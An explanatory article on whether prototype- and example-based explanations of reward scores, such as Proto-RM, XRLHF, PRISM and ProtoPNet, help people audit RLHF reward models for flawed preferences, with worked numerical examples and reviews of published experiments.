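# Do prototype explanations of reward scores help people audit reward models?

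## Reward scores, their flaws and explanation by prototype

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like that answer. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train a language model that can already write fluently. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use reward models for simpler tasks, such as picking the best of several drafts or filtering training data.

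A fault in the scores can therefore end up in the chatbot, and a score alone reveals little about why the model gave it. In early 2024, Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* listed the scores one publicly available reward model gave a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.3. Adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.2, and two words later it was back at 2.4. Unfinished sentences are an unfair test, but nobody could explain the changes. Developers with far more resources have the same trouble. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), writing from OpenAI, said in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that "we often don't deeply understand what the RM is actually rewarding".

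One proposal is to explain reward scores by example. The overseer sees a new answer, its score, and a similar stored answer that is said to account for the score. The idea comes from image recognition, where a network called ProtoPNet explains a label by showing similar patches of training photographs. Proto-RM applies the same idea to reward models. Whether such examples help people find a reward model's faults is disputed, and most of the relevant experiments used image classifiers.

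### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. A single comparison is therefore noisy evidence of what people like, and the standard method models the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

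That recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one beats another depend on the gap between them:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and answer a scores 2.0 while answer b scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 of 100 labellers would choose a.

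Training compares such predictions with what labellers chose. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the labeller picked a and 1.70 if the labeller picked b. The algorithm then changes the network's weights to lower the total penalty, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. The push is strongest for pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

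The network usually starts as a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common construction. A language model turns a text into long internal lists of numbers, called embeddings, one for each word or word fragment. The last embedding can carry information about all the text before it. Developers add a small layer that multiplies each number in the last embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the reward. Two answers with nearly the same embedding must therefore get nearly the same score, and explanation by example relies on this.

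### Why one score means little

Only the gap enters the formula. Add 100 to both scores in the example and they become 102.0 and 100.5. The gap is still 1.5 and the prediction still 82 percent. The added number may also differ from prompt to prompt. If c(x) is any quantity that depends on the prompt x alone, then

(r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x)) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

and every comparison between answers to x comes out as before. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a term. They prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and also lead to the same best language model under the usual RLHF objective. Training on pairs has no means of choosing between them, so developers fix the zero point by hand if they want one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with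 human feedback* the OpenAI team shifted the scores until answers written by its labellers averaged zero.

A reward score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 does not by itself show that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to a different prompt that scored 1.0.

In practice, the prompt-dependent part of a reward score carries some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled answers to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public collection in which people had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 percent that a reward model scored highest. With six open reward models, the selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random draw. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which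 doesn't change the ranking of answers within a prompt. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the models had been trained only on pairs, so their objective did not require scores to be comparable across prompts, yet their ratings fell at least as much as those of most of the others. Explaining a score by comparing a new answer with a stored answer to a different prompt can therefore be somewhat informative, even though training did not ensure that the two scores are comparable.

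### One-word answers to loaded questions

A misspecified preference is a rule the reward model has learned that departs from what its makers want. For example, a model may score longer answers higher whether or not they are more correct. A model can predict human choices well and still have this flaw, because the labellers may share the preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that Bradley–Terry scores perfectly fit a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Wherever that preference outweighs the difference in quality that the labeller noticed, the scores rank the worse answer first. Testing the model on more comparisons from the same people would not reveal the flaw.

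The most thorough documented case is a study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They tested ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all built on language models from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family. The researchers gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every possible one-token answer by score, so they did not have to guess beforehand which answers might be revealing. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, either a word or a piece of one, and the vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. The researchers then repeated the exercise with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

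The scale of raw reward scores is arbitrary. For example, two versions of one developer's model, both based on the same Gemma model, gave average scores of −30.4 and −9.3 to the same vocabulary. The top-ranked words differed sharply between two small models from another developer. The Gemma-based one had variants of "love" and "wonder" at the top, while the Llama-based one had "freedom". At the bottom, the Gemma-based model had slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of computer code. These differences matter because developers tend to treat well-ranked reward models as interchangeable.

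Some of the patterns look like plain faults. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" −11.3, lower than "jihadists" at −11.1. Because such low scores might only reflect that the name of any group of people is an odd answer to the question, Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with human ones. These came from the website EloEverything, where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, the users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the ten models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that training meant to make chatbots harmless caused this, because the names of minorities appear so often in answers that labellers reject as offensive. They could not check this because the developers document their training data poorly.

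Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and in all ten for "best". This is partly harmless, because pleasant words are common. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect held in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Under "greatest", scores separated positive words from one another more finely than negative ones. Under "worst", this pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal clearly. Christian and colleagues point out that labellers almost always choose the better answer and hardly ever the worse one, which might leave reward models less able to tell harmful responses apart, where fine distinctions matter most for safety.

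How much of this is error depends on the standard of comparison, and the study's standard is rough. EloEverything's users are volunteers who saw pictures, and they do not represent any population. The models' rankings agreed only moderately with the users' (an average rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) and more closely with one another's (0.55). One-word answers are also far from what chatbots write, and the study did not test whether the biases carry over to a trained chatbot.

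A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced one of the differences to the underlying language models. Llama-based reward models favour words about achievement and independence, while Gemma-based ones favour words about love and friendship. The language models show the same split before any reward training, and it persisted when the researchers trained reward models on both families with identical preference data. This makes it harder to explain scores by pointing to training comparisons, because the preferences differed even when the comparisons were the same.

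Exhaustive search is practical only for one-token answers. A Gemma vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, and real answers run to hundreds of tokens. An auditor can therefore examine only a few ordinary answers, which may not include those that reveal the reward model's flaws. Prototypes are one way to choose which answers to examine.

### Prototypes and exemplars

The vocabulary of prototypes comes from the psychology of categories. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) describes two long-standing rival theories of how people categorize new things. In the first, people compare a new thing with a prototype, which summarizes the category's central tendency. In the second, they compare it with exemplars, the individual cases they remember. A prototype is compact, but it omits how much the category's members vary.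 For example, watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two in size is more likely to be a watermelon. Someone who remembered only the average of each could not work that out.

In machine learning both are points in a space. The simplest method that uses them is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores a set of labelled points and gives a new input the label of the closest one. For a reward model, the space is the embedding space, and a prototype is a stored point that represents a group of answers. The network compares new answers with it. A prototype may be a real case or one that an algorithm has made up. Zubek and Kuncheva note that made-up points can be physically impossible, but that this doesn't matter as long as they separate the categories.

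If people have to inspect prototypes, it matters whether each one corresponds to a real example. Suppose three answers have embeddings simplified to two numbers, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A learned prototype might settle at their average, (0.67, 0.67), which has no text to read. Projection gives the auditor a text by moving the prototype to the nearest real training example, here (1, 1). But that example has its own topic, length and tone, and the auditor has to work out which of these the group shares. Explanations that show the nearest real neighbours instead of a prototype leave the same problem. Both kinds are case-based explanations.

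### What would count as help

Auditing a reward model means trying to find out whether it has learned a misspecified preference, and if so, which one. An explanation helps if auditors who have it catch more flawed models without also flagging more sound ones. Suppose ten of twenty reward models are flawed. Without examples, auditors flag six of the flawed models and two of the sound ones. With examples, they flag eight and four. They judge fourteen of the twenty correctly either way, so the examples have made them flag more models without making them more accurate.

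Auditors' confidence should also match their accuracy, so that about nine in ten of the verdicts they hold with 90 percent confidence are right. Examples that raise confidence without improving accuracy do harm, because a team that trusts an audit that found no flaws stops looking for them.

Prototype explanations also have to work better than just looking at what a reward model scores highly, which takes almost no effort. A reader of *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, a LessWrong post about another way of interpreting reward models, asked how that method compared with this simple check. The reader wrote that people at AI companies already do the check, and that it has exposed strong spurious preferences such as the one for length.

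Supporters of prototypes argue that a concrete example lets people check the grounds for a score and so notice a bad rule. Critics argue that the similarity a network computes often differs from the similarity a person sees, so a plausible example makes a bad score look justified. Others argue that examples help only alongside contrasts and tests of what changes the score. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) provides such contrasts. In a method called *RATE*, a language model rewrites answers to change one attribute, and researchers measure the effect on the reward.

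## How a reward score can be explained by training examples

Two systems connect a reward score to training examples by explicit arithmetic. Proto-RM builds prototypes into the reward model, so every score depends on them. XRLHF takes an ordinary trained reward model and searches its training data for comparisons that together account for a given score. Both teams wanted to train better chatbots, and neither tested whether people learn anything from the examples.

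### A score as a weighted average

*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Proto-RM, a method intended to train a reward model on fewer human comparisons. The reward model starts from GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. Proto-RM adds one step just before the small linear layer that Lambert describes. It replaces the answer's embedding with a blend of prototypes, and the layer scores the blend.

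The prototypes come in two classes, one for answers that labellers chose and one for answers that they rejected. To create a prototype, the researchers average the embeddings of two answers picked at random from its class. During training, the algorithm adds a prototype whenever an answer is further than a certain distance from every existing prototype in its class. An extra term in the training objective keeps the average distance between prototypes near a preset value so that they don't crowd together.

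To blend the prototypes, the network measures how far each one lies from the new answer. Write e for the answer's embedding, p₁ to p_K for the prototypes, and d(e, p_k) for the squared distance between e and prototype k. The weight of prototype k is

w_k = exp(−d(e, p_k)) / [exp(−d(e, p₁)) + … + exp(−d(e, p_K))]

This formula is a softmax. It makes every weight positive, gives nearer prototypes more weight, and makes the weights add up to 1. The new embedding is the weighted average of the prototypes:

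e′ = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The linear layer multiplies e′ by a list of learned numbers v and adds a constant b. Because the weights add up to 1, the constant can go inside the sum:

score = v·e′ + b = w₁(v·p₁ + b) + … + w_K(v·p_K + b)

Each bracket is the score the linear layer would give a single prototype, so an answer's score is a weighted average of the prototypes' scores. Zhang and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but it follows from their equations.

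Suppose three prototypes lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a new answer, and their own scores are 2, 1.5 and −1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The answer's score is

0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1.5 + 0.090 × (−1) = 1.61

The closest prototype contributes 1.33 of the score. The three contributions sum to the score with no remainder, and few explanations of neural networks are this exact.

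An average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so no answer could score above 2 or below −1 with these prototypes. But the weights don't show whether the answer resembles any prototype. Adding 100 to each distance, to make them 101, 102 and 103, shrinks every exponential by the same factor, so the weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the score is still 1.61. An overseer who saw only the weights would get the same explanation for a close match and for an answer unlike anything in the training data, so the overseer needs the distances as well.

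Zhang and colleagues give a second version of the blending formula, which divides the result by the number of prototypes, and their pseudocode refers to that version. With three prototypes and no constant b, the score in the example would be 0.54 instead of 1.61. The prototypes' relative contributions would not change, and scores would still be comparable between answers if each score was computed from the same number of prototypes.

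### Choosing a class without a label

The example leaves out the two classes, chosen and rejected. In training, each answer is labelled with its class. For a chosen answer, the algorithm sets the distance to every rejected prototype to infinity, which makes those prototypes' weights zero. For a rejected answer, it does the reverse. A new answer has no label, and Zhang and colleagues write only that its class depends on the proportion of chosen and rejected prototypes "within the adjacent prototypes". This sounds like a vote among the nearest prototypes, but they don't say how many are counted.

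The class assigned to an answer can affect its score more than the weights do. Suppose the prototypes with scores of 2 and 1.5 belong to the chosen class and the one with a score of −1 belongs to the rejected class. If the vote assigns the answer to the chosen class, the weights become 0.731 and 0.269 and the score is 1.87. If the vote assigns it to the rejected class, only one prototype remains and the score is −1. A slight rewording that changed the result of the vote would change the score by almost three points, even though the answer's embedding had hardly changed. A list of prototypes and weights would not explain this difference unless it also included the vote.

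If the label decides during training which prototypes an answer is compared with, the network can satisfy its objective by giving all chosen prototypes high scores and all rejected prototypes low ones, whatever the answers contain. The published test results suggest that Proto-RM did not use labels this way in testing, because accuracy would then have been nearly perfect on every dataset, and on one it was about 60 percent. It is unclear how Proto-RM picked the class of prototypes in those tests, and anyone who wanted to explain its scores would first have to find out.

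### Prototypes without texts

A person can use the weighted average only if each prototype comes with a text, and Proto-RM's prototypes have none. Most begin as the average of two embeddings, and training then adjusts them to lower the loss. Even a prototype that began as the embedding of a single answer moves away from it during training, and the answer's own embedding changes too. The method has no projection step, and Zhang and colleagues don't show which real answers end up closest to a prototype.

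An auditor could project the prototypes onto real examples after training, but the real examples would have different scores. Suppose the closest prototype in the example scores 2, but the real answer nearest to it scores 1.4. With the weights held fixed, the total falls from 1.61 to 1.21, so the texts no longer account for the model's score, which is still 1.61.

A cleaner approach would be to fix the prototypes to real examples and train the rest of the network around them. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that learn by trial and error. An algorithm first finds prototypes and matches each to its nearest real training instance. A second stage keeps these prototypes fixed and trains a network to predict the agent's actions from them. The network performs as well as the original agent. In principle, prototypes can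 also work for text. Wei and Zhu (2025) built *ProtoLens*, a text classifier that compares prototypes with short spans of a document and keeps each prototype aligned with examples that people can understand. Its accuracy was competitive with other classifiers. A reward model could presumably use either technique, though how much accuracy it would lose is an open question.

### What Zhang and colleagues measured

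The experiments on Proto-RM mostly concern data efficiency. Zhang and colleagues trained it and an ordinary reward model on 5, 10 and 20 percent of three collections of human comparisons. They counted how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, 20% of data | Proto-RM, 20% of data | Ordinary model, all data |
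|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to questions) | 58.41% | 60.56% | 60.17% |
| Pairwise (answers to instructions) | 99.45% | 99.84% | 99.89% |
| Summarize (summaries of online posts) | 67.46% | 68.72% | 68.88% |

With a fifth of the data, Proto-RM roughly matched an ordinary model trained on all of it. This advantage is smaller than it sounds because the ordinary model lost little when its data was cut, dropping only 1.4 points on the summaries, for example. On WebGPT, Proto-RM's gain over the ordinary model was uneven, at 1.48 points with 5 percent of the data, 0.44 with 10 percent and 2.15 with 20 percent. The last gain is partly due to the ordinary model doing slightly worse with 20 percent of the data than with 10. Proto-RM took about 28 percent longer to train and test.

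Usefully for an auditor, passing every score through prototypes did not make the model less accurate, even though the blend discards anything in an answer that no prototype shares. But training could move these prototypes wherever that improved the predictions. Prototypes tied to real texts could not be moved this way, so the result may not apply to them.

Zhang and colleagues also used each reward model to train GPT-J and asked five people to rate its summaries out of ten. All five gave higher average ratings to the summaries from the model trained with Proto-RM, by 0.14 to 0.36 points. None of the raters saw a prototype or tried to work out what the reward model had learned.

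### XRLHF: adding up training comparisons

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents XRLHF, a method that starts from a chatbot's bad answer and looks for the training comparisons that led the reward model to score it highly. It returns real texts but has no prototypes. The method works on any reward model that ends in a linear layer. It uses the embedding just before that layer, which the paper calls the features and writes as φ. The score is θ·φ, where θ is the layer's learned weights.

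The training data consists of pairs of answers, whereas the thing to explain is a single answer. XRLHF gets around this by subtracting the features of the rejected answer in each pair from those of the preferred one:

Δᵢ = φ(preferred answer i) − φ(rejected answer i)

Multiplying this difference by θ gives the margin by which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the other one. Training on pairs increases these margins, so a new answer whose features resemble such a difference should also score highly.

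Taking the most similar difference as the explanation would be simple but imprecise, because even the nearest one may be far away. Liu and colleagues instead look for a convex combination, which is a weighted average whose weights are all zero or positive and add up to 1. The points that such averages can reach make up the convex hull of the differences. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle between them. If the new answer's features lie in the hull, there are weights ωᵢ such that

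φ(new answer) = ω₁Δ₁ + … + ωₙΔₙ

Multiplying both sides by θ gives

score(new answer) = ω₁ × margin₁ + … + ωₙ × marginₙ

The score is then exactly the weighted average of the margins, however far away the individual pairs are, provided the linear layer adds no constant. A constant would raise the score of the new answer but cancel out of every margin.

The training pairs that explain a score need not look like the answer being scored. Suppose each answer has two features, friendliness and detail, and θ is (3, 1). A new answer about job interviews has features (0.5, 0.5) and scores 2. One training pair is about recipes. Its preferred answer has features (5, 3) and its rejected answer has (4, 3), so the difference is (1, 0) and the margin is 3. Another pair is about car repair. Its preferred answer has features (2, 6) and its rejected answer has (2, 5), so the difference is (0, 1) and the margin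 is 1. Averaging the two differences with equal weights gives (0.5, 0.5), and averaging the margins gives 2. The explanation is exact, yet neither pair is about job interviews, and all four training answers have features far from the new answer's. The calculation uses only the differences between preferred and rejected answers, while a person reading the texts also sees everything else in them.

The same score can also have several exact explanations. Two other pairs, with differences of (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), have margins of 3.5 and 0.5, and they too average to (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 2. To choose a set, XRLHF ranks the training pairs by how close their differences are to the new answer's features. It then adds pairs one at a time, nearest first, until some weighted average of their differences equals those features. Here it would pick these two pairs, because their differences are closer.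 A rule that picked the other set would give the auditor different texts for the same score.

### Answers outside the hull

If an answer's features lie outside the hull, no exact combination exists, so XRLHF explains the nearest point in the hull instead. The difference between the answer's score and that point's score stays unexplained, and Liu and colleagues don't report how large it was in their experiments.

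Most answers probably lay outside the hull. Subtracting the features of the two answers in a pair tends to remove what they have in common, such as the topic of the prompt, but the features of a single answer still contain it. The number of pairs that XRLHF returned also suggests this. One experiment used opt-1.3B, a Meta language model with 1.3 billion parameters, whose embeddings contain 2,048 numbers. Just as writing a typical point inside a triangle as an average requires all three corners, writing a typical point inside a hull in 2,048 dimensions requires 2,049 pairs. XRLHF returned a total of 1,073 pairs for about 147 bad answers. If the reward model's embeddings were the same size, almost all of these explanations must have described a substitute point at the edge of the hull, and the exact formula would apply only roughly to the answer itself.

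### Reading the pairs

Liu and colleagues print one explanation in full. A user wanted to look professional for a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop, and the chatbot suggested soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose T-shirt or a cropped sweater. The researchers picked two examples they considered representative from the training pairs that XRLHF identified.

One of the pairs answers a question about comfortable trousers for girls. The preferred answer recommends leggings, high-waisted trousers and flared ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this pair misled the chatbot into suggesting casual clothes. The preferred answer's wording is very similar to the chatbot's. But the rejected answer recommends jeans, khakis and workout pants, which are just as casual. Since XRLHF uses the difference between the two answers, casualness is probably not what this pair contributed. The preferred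 answer is also longer, chattier and more focused on fashion, and any of these could be the relevant difference.

In the other pair, a user who can't afford a stylist asks what to wear to an interview. The preferred answer suggests nicer clothes the user already owns or, failing that, hiring a stylist anyway. The researchers suggest that this pair may have taught the chatbot to recommend something stylish. That is possible, but XRLHF only finds the pairs and has no step to test such interpretations, so a person has to guess what about them mattered.

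### Unlearning the pairs

In the experiments, an algorithm rather than a person used the pairs. It ran the trained reward model's training in reverse on them, which made the labellers' choices less likely under the model. It then used the altered reward to train the chatbot further on the prompts where the chatbot had done badly, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on the others.

Chatbots improved more when they were trained with XRLHF. In one test, GPT-4 compared opt-1.3B's answers before and after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained model won on 68.0 percent of test prompts without XRLHF and on 78.5 percent with it. Across eight combinations of language model, task and training algorithm, the gains from XRLHF ranged from 4.1 to 13.3 points.

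Liu and colleagues take such improvements as evidence that XRLHF had found the pairs responsible for the bad answers. This evidence is indirect, because extra training on the prompts where the chatbot had failed might help whichever pairs the algorithm unlearned, and the researchers did not try unlearning random pairs for comparison. The way they did the extra training clearly mattered, since GPT-4 preferred the improved opt-1.3B to the PPO version on 70.8 percent of the 500 prompts set aside for this purpose with the penalty, but only 39.2 percent without it. Another technique, influence functions, addresses responsibility more directly by estimating how a model would change if a training example were missing.

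People sorted only 50 answers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones to set a threshold, and a separate reward model used that threshold to sort the rest. XRLHF therefore explains answers that a person or another model has already marked as bad. Its output of about a thousand pairs is convenient for an unlearning algorithm but a lot for an auditor to read.

### Newer designs

No reward model published by early December 2026 appears to have prototypes that a person can read. *P-GenRM* (2026) has prototypes, but each one represents a group of users with similar preferences, which helps the model adapt its scores to a person for whom it has little data. *Relic* (2025) instead retrieves relevant examples and puts them in the reward model's prompt, to score answers in Indian languages with little training data. A person can read these examples, and they affect the score, but no formula gives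 each one's share of it.

Other recent work explains reward scores without examples. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) computes the score from internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the score down into concepts that people can understand. *RewardExplainer* (2026) produces written descriptions of what a reward model scores and checks them against edited answers.

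The most developed system with readable prototypes is a language model. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, called PRISM, that predict each next token through prototypes. PRISM splits the final embedding z into two parts:

z = a₁p₁ + … + a_k p_k + remainder

Here a₁ to a_k are the similarities between z and the closest prototypes, and the remainder is whatever the prototypes don't capture. For example, one small model had to continue a story after the words "it can be fixed with a little". One prototype made "love", "care" and "effort" more likely, and the training passages closest to it were about the same things.

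The output layer is linear, so a reward model could use the same split. Each prototype would have a fixed reward, and the score would be the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the prototype's similarity to the answer, plus the remainder's contribution. This would avoid one weakness of Proto-RM, because the similarities in PRISM don't have to add up to 1. An answer unlike any prototype would have low similarities and a large remainder, so the overseer could see that the examples explained little.

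PRISM adds terms to the training objective that pull prototypes towards real training data, instead of using projection. Ley and colleagues argue that a prototype for language should represent a neighbourhood of similar contexts, not one particular token. In models trained on simple children's stories, the extra terms raised a measure of how close prototypes are to real tokens in context from 0.18 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The models predicted text almost as well as they did without the terms.

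That result required training the whole model from scratch. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a language model that had already been trained, the same measure reached 0.47 at best. Developers usually build reward models from trained language models, so a readable reward model might have to be built from one that was trained with prototypes from the start.

PRISM also uses its prototypes only at the output, as Ley and colleagues point out, and Proto-RM and XRLHF use their examples the same way. All three methods take the final embedding as given, so they can identify which stored examples an answer is close to, but not whether its length, tone or correctness put it there.

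## The case that prototypes help auditors

Supporters of prototypes think that knowing which stored examples an output rests on gives an auditor much useful information, even when nobody can explain why the network placed an input near them. If the network computes its output from the examples, the auditor can be sure that they affected it. The auditor can also delete an example that reveals a fault, and may be able to predict where the model will fail. Researchers have tested these ideas on photo and short-text classifiers and on a simulated car, so any benefit for auditing reward models is an inference.

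### Examples that take part in the computation

Researchers produce many explanations of neural networks by running a second procedure on a trained network. The procedure may mark the pixels that seem to have mattered most, but the marks play no part in the network's decision and can misdescribe it. Chen, Li and colleagues designed ProtoPNet to avoid this problem (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). They write that its explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc".

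They trained ProtoPNet to distinguish 200 species of bird. An ordinary image network first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each with its own embedding. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species. It measures the distance from every prototype to all 49 patches and keeps the closest patch. If D is the squared distance between the two, their similarity is

similarity = log[(D + 1) / (D + ε)]

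where ε is a small number that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2. A squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. As in PRISM, an input unlike anything in the training data gets low similarities throughout.

ProtoPNet then multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.89 points to the woodpecker's score. Anyone can check the sum and look at the stored patch used for each similarity.

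Training has three stages. The first adjusts the embeddings and the prototypes together, pulling at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushing all patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, moves each prototype to the nearest training patch of the same species. The third refits the weights and penalizes using prototypes of one species as evidence against another, so the finished network relies mostly on resemblance and seldom on ruling species out.

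Because of projection, the patch a person sees corresponds to the exact point that the network compares with new photographs. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the right species' score leads by enough. This guarantee is fairly weak, since with ten prototypes per species the formula requires a lead of at least 14 points, more than the woodpecker's head and wing contributed together. In practice, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same image networks without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six networks.

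A reward model of this kind would score an answer by adding up its similarities to stored passages, each multiplied by a weight, and an auditor could list the passages with the largest weights. XRLHF offers less assurance because it picks its training pairs after the fact. *This Looks Like That* shows that the displayed patches enter the calculation, but it has no experiment with users to test whether people learn anything from them. Critics also dispute that the computed similarity matches the similarity people see.

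### Deleting a prototype

Removing a prototype that contributes to the output changes the model. The simplest way to remove one is to set its weight to zero, but this tends to reduce accuracy because the other weights were trained with that prototype in place. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a tool called Proto-RSet. A Rashomon set is a collection of different models that perform a task almost equally well. Proto-RSet keeps a ProtoPNet's embeddings and prototypes fixed and describes all the final-layer weights that keep the training loss below a chosen limit.

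The loss rises roughly quadratically near the best weights, so the acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid around them. The weights that set one prototype to zero form a plane, and every point where this plane crosses the ellipsoid is a model that works about as well without that prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no such model exists, and the tool warns the user.

Suppose two prototypes partly duplicate each other and both have a best weight of 1. Changing the weights by a and b raises the loss by

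½(a² + 1.6ab + b²)

Deleting the first prototype sets a to −1. The loss then rises by 0.50 if the second weight stays at 1, but by only 0.18 if it grows to 1.8. With a limit of 0.2, the user can therefore delete the first prototype only if the second weight increases. Similarly, in one of the real models, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of a rather different one. An auditor who deletes a prototype should also inspect those that gain weight, since they may have the same fault.

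To test Proto-RSet with people, Donnelly and colleagues planted a flaw by adding a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The network learned to rely on the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computation. ProtoPDebug, an earlier tool that retrains the network, needed 93.7 minutes of computation for the same removals. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points with Proto-RSet, compared with 6.4 points when the researchers just set the removed prototypes' weights to zero.

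These participants fixed a visible flaw that the researchers had described to them beforehand. They also disagreed about which prototypes had the flaw. Everyone worked on the same model, but the number of prototypes each person removed had a standard deviation of 44.6, so some people must have missed many affected prototypes or deleted sound ones.

A second test had no planted flaw. Donnelly and colleagues examined a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Ten of its 21 prototypes either duplicated another prototype or did not focus on the lesion. The researchers removed nine of them, and accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. The tool warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9 percent. This test comes closer to discovering a flaw, because the researchers found the bad prototypes by inspecting them. But they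 already knew that medical versions of ProtoPNet often have duplicate prototypes and prototypes that focus on irrelevant areas, and no outside auditors took part.

In principle, Proto-RSet could work for a reward model. If the score is a weighted sum of similarities, the Bradley–Terry loss has a similar shape to the loss that Proto-RSet analyses. But the tool's warnings would be harder to interpret, because developers measure a reward model's accuracy against labellers' choices. If the labellers favoured long answers, deleting a prototype that represented length would lower the measured accuracy. The tool might then report that the model needs the prototype the auditor wanted to remove.

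### Correcting prototypes with ratings

Inspecting thousands of prototypes one at a time is slow. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) describe a method called R3. They collected a small number of human ratings and used them to train a reward model that could rate every prototype. This reward model scores an image classifier's explanations rather than a chatbot's answers.

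Raters saw bird photographs overlaid with a heat map of where a prototype matched, and rated each one from 1 to 5. Under the rubric, a rating depended first on how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird, and raters could add or subtract a point for how characteristic the highlighted body part was. Six people rated each of 700 combinations of photograph and prototype, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They paired 500 of the combinations with one another, dropped pairs with nearly equal averages, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the roughly 49,000 comparisons that remained. On pairs formed from the other 200 combinations, the model picked the higher-rated one 90 percent of the time.

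R3 then changes the classifier in three steps. Reweighing moves prototypes with mediocre scores towards patches that score better. Reselection replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen training patches of the same species that score high enough. Retraining adjusts the whole network to the new prototypes, which is essential for accuracy. In one version of ProtoPNet, accuracy fell from 77.6 to 50.4 percent after the first two steps and rose to 79.6 percent after the third. Five of the six versions ended up 0.8 to 2.0 points more accurate than before, and the sixth lost 0.3 points.

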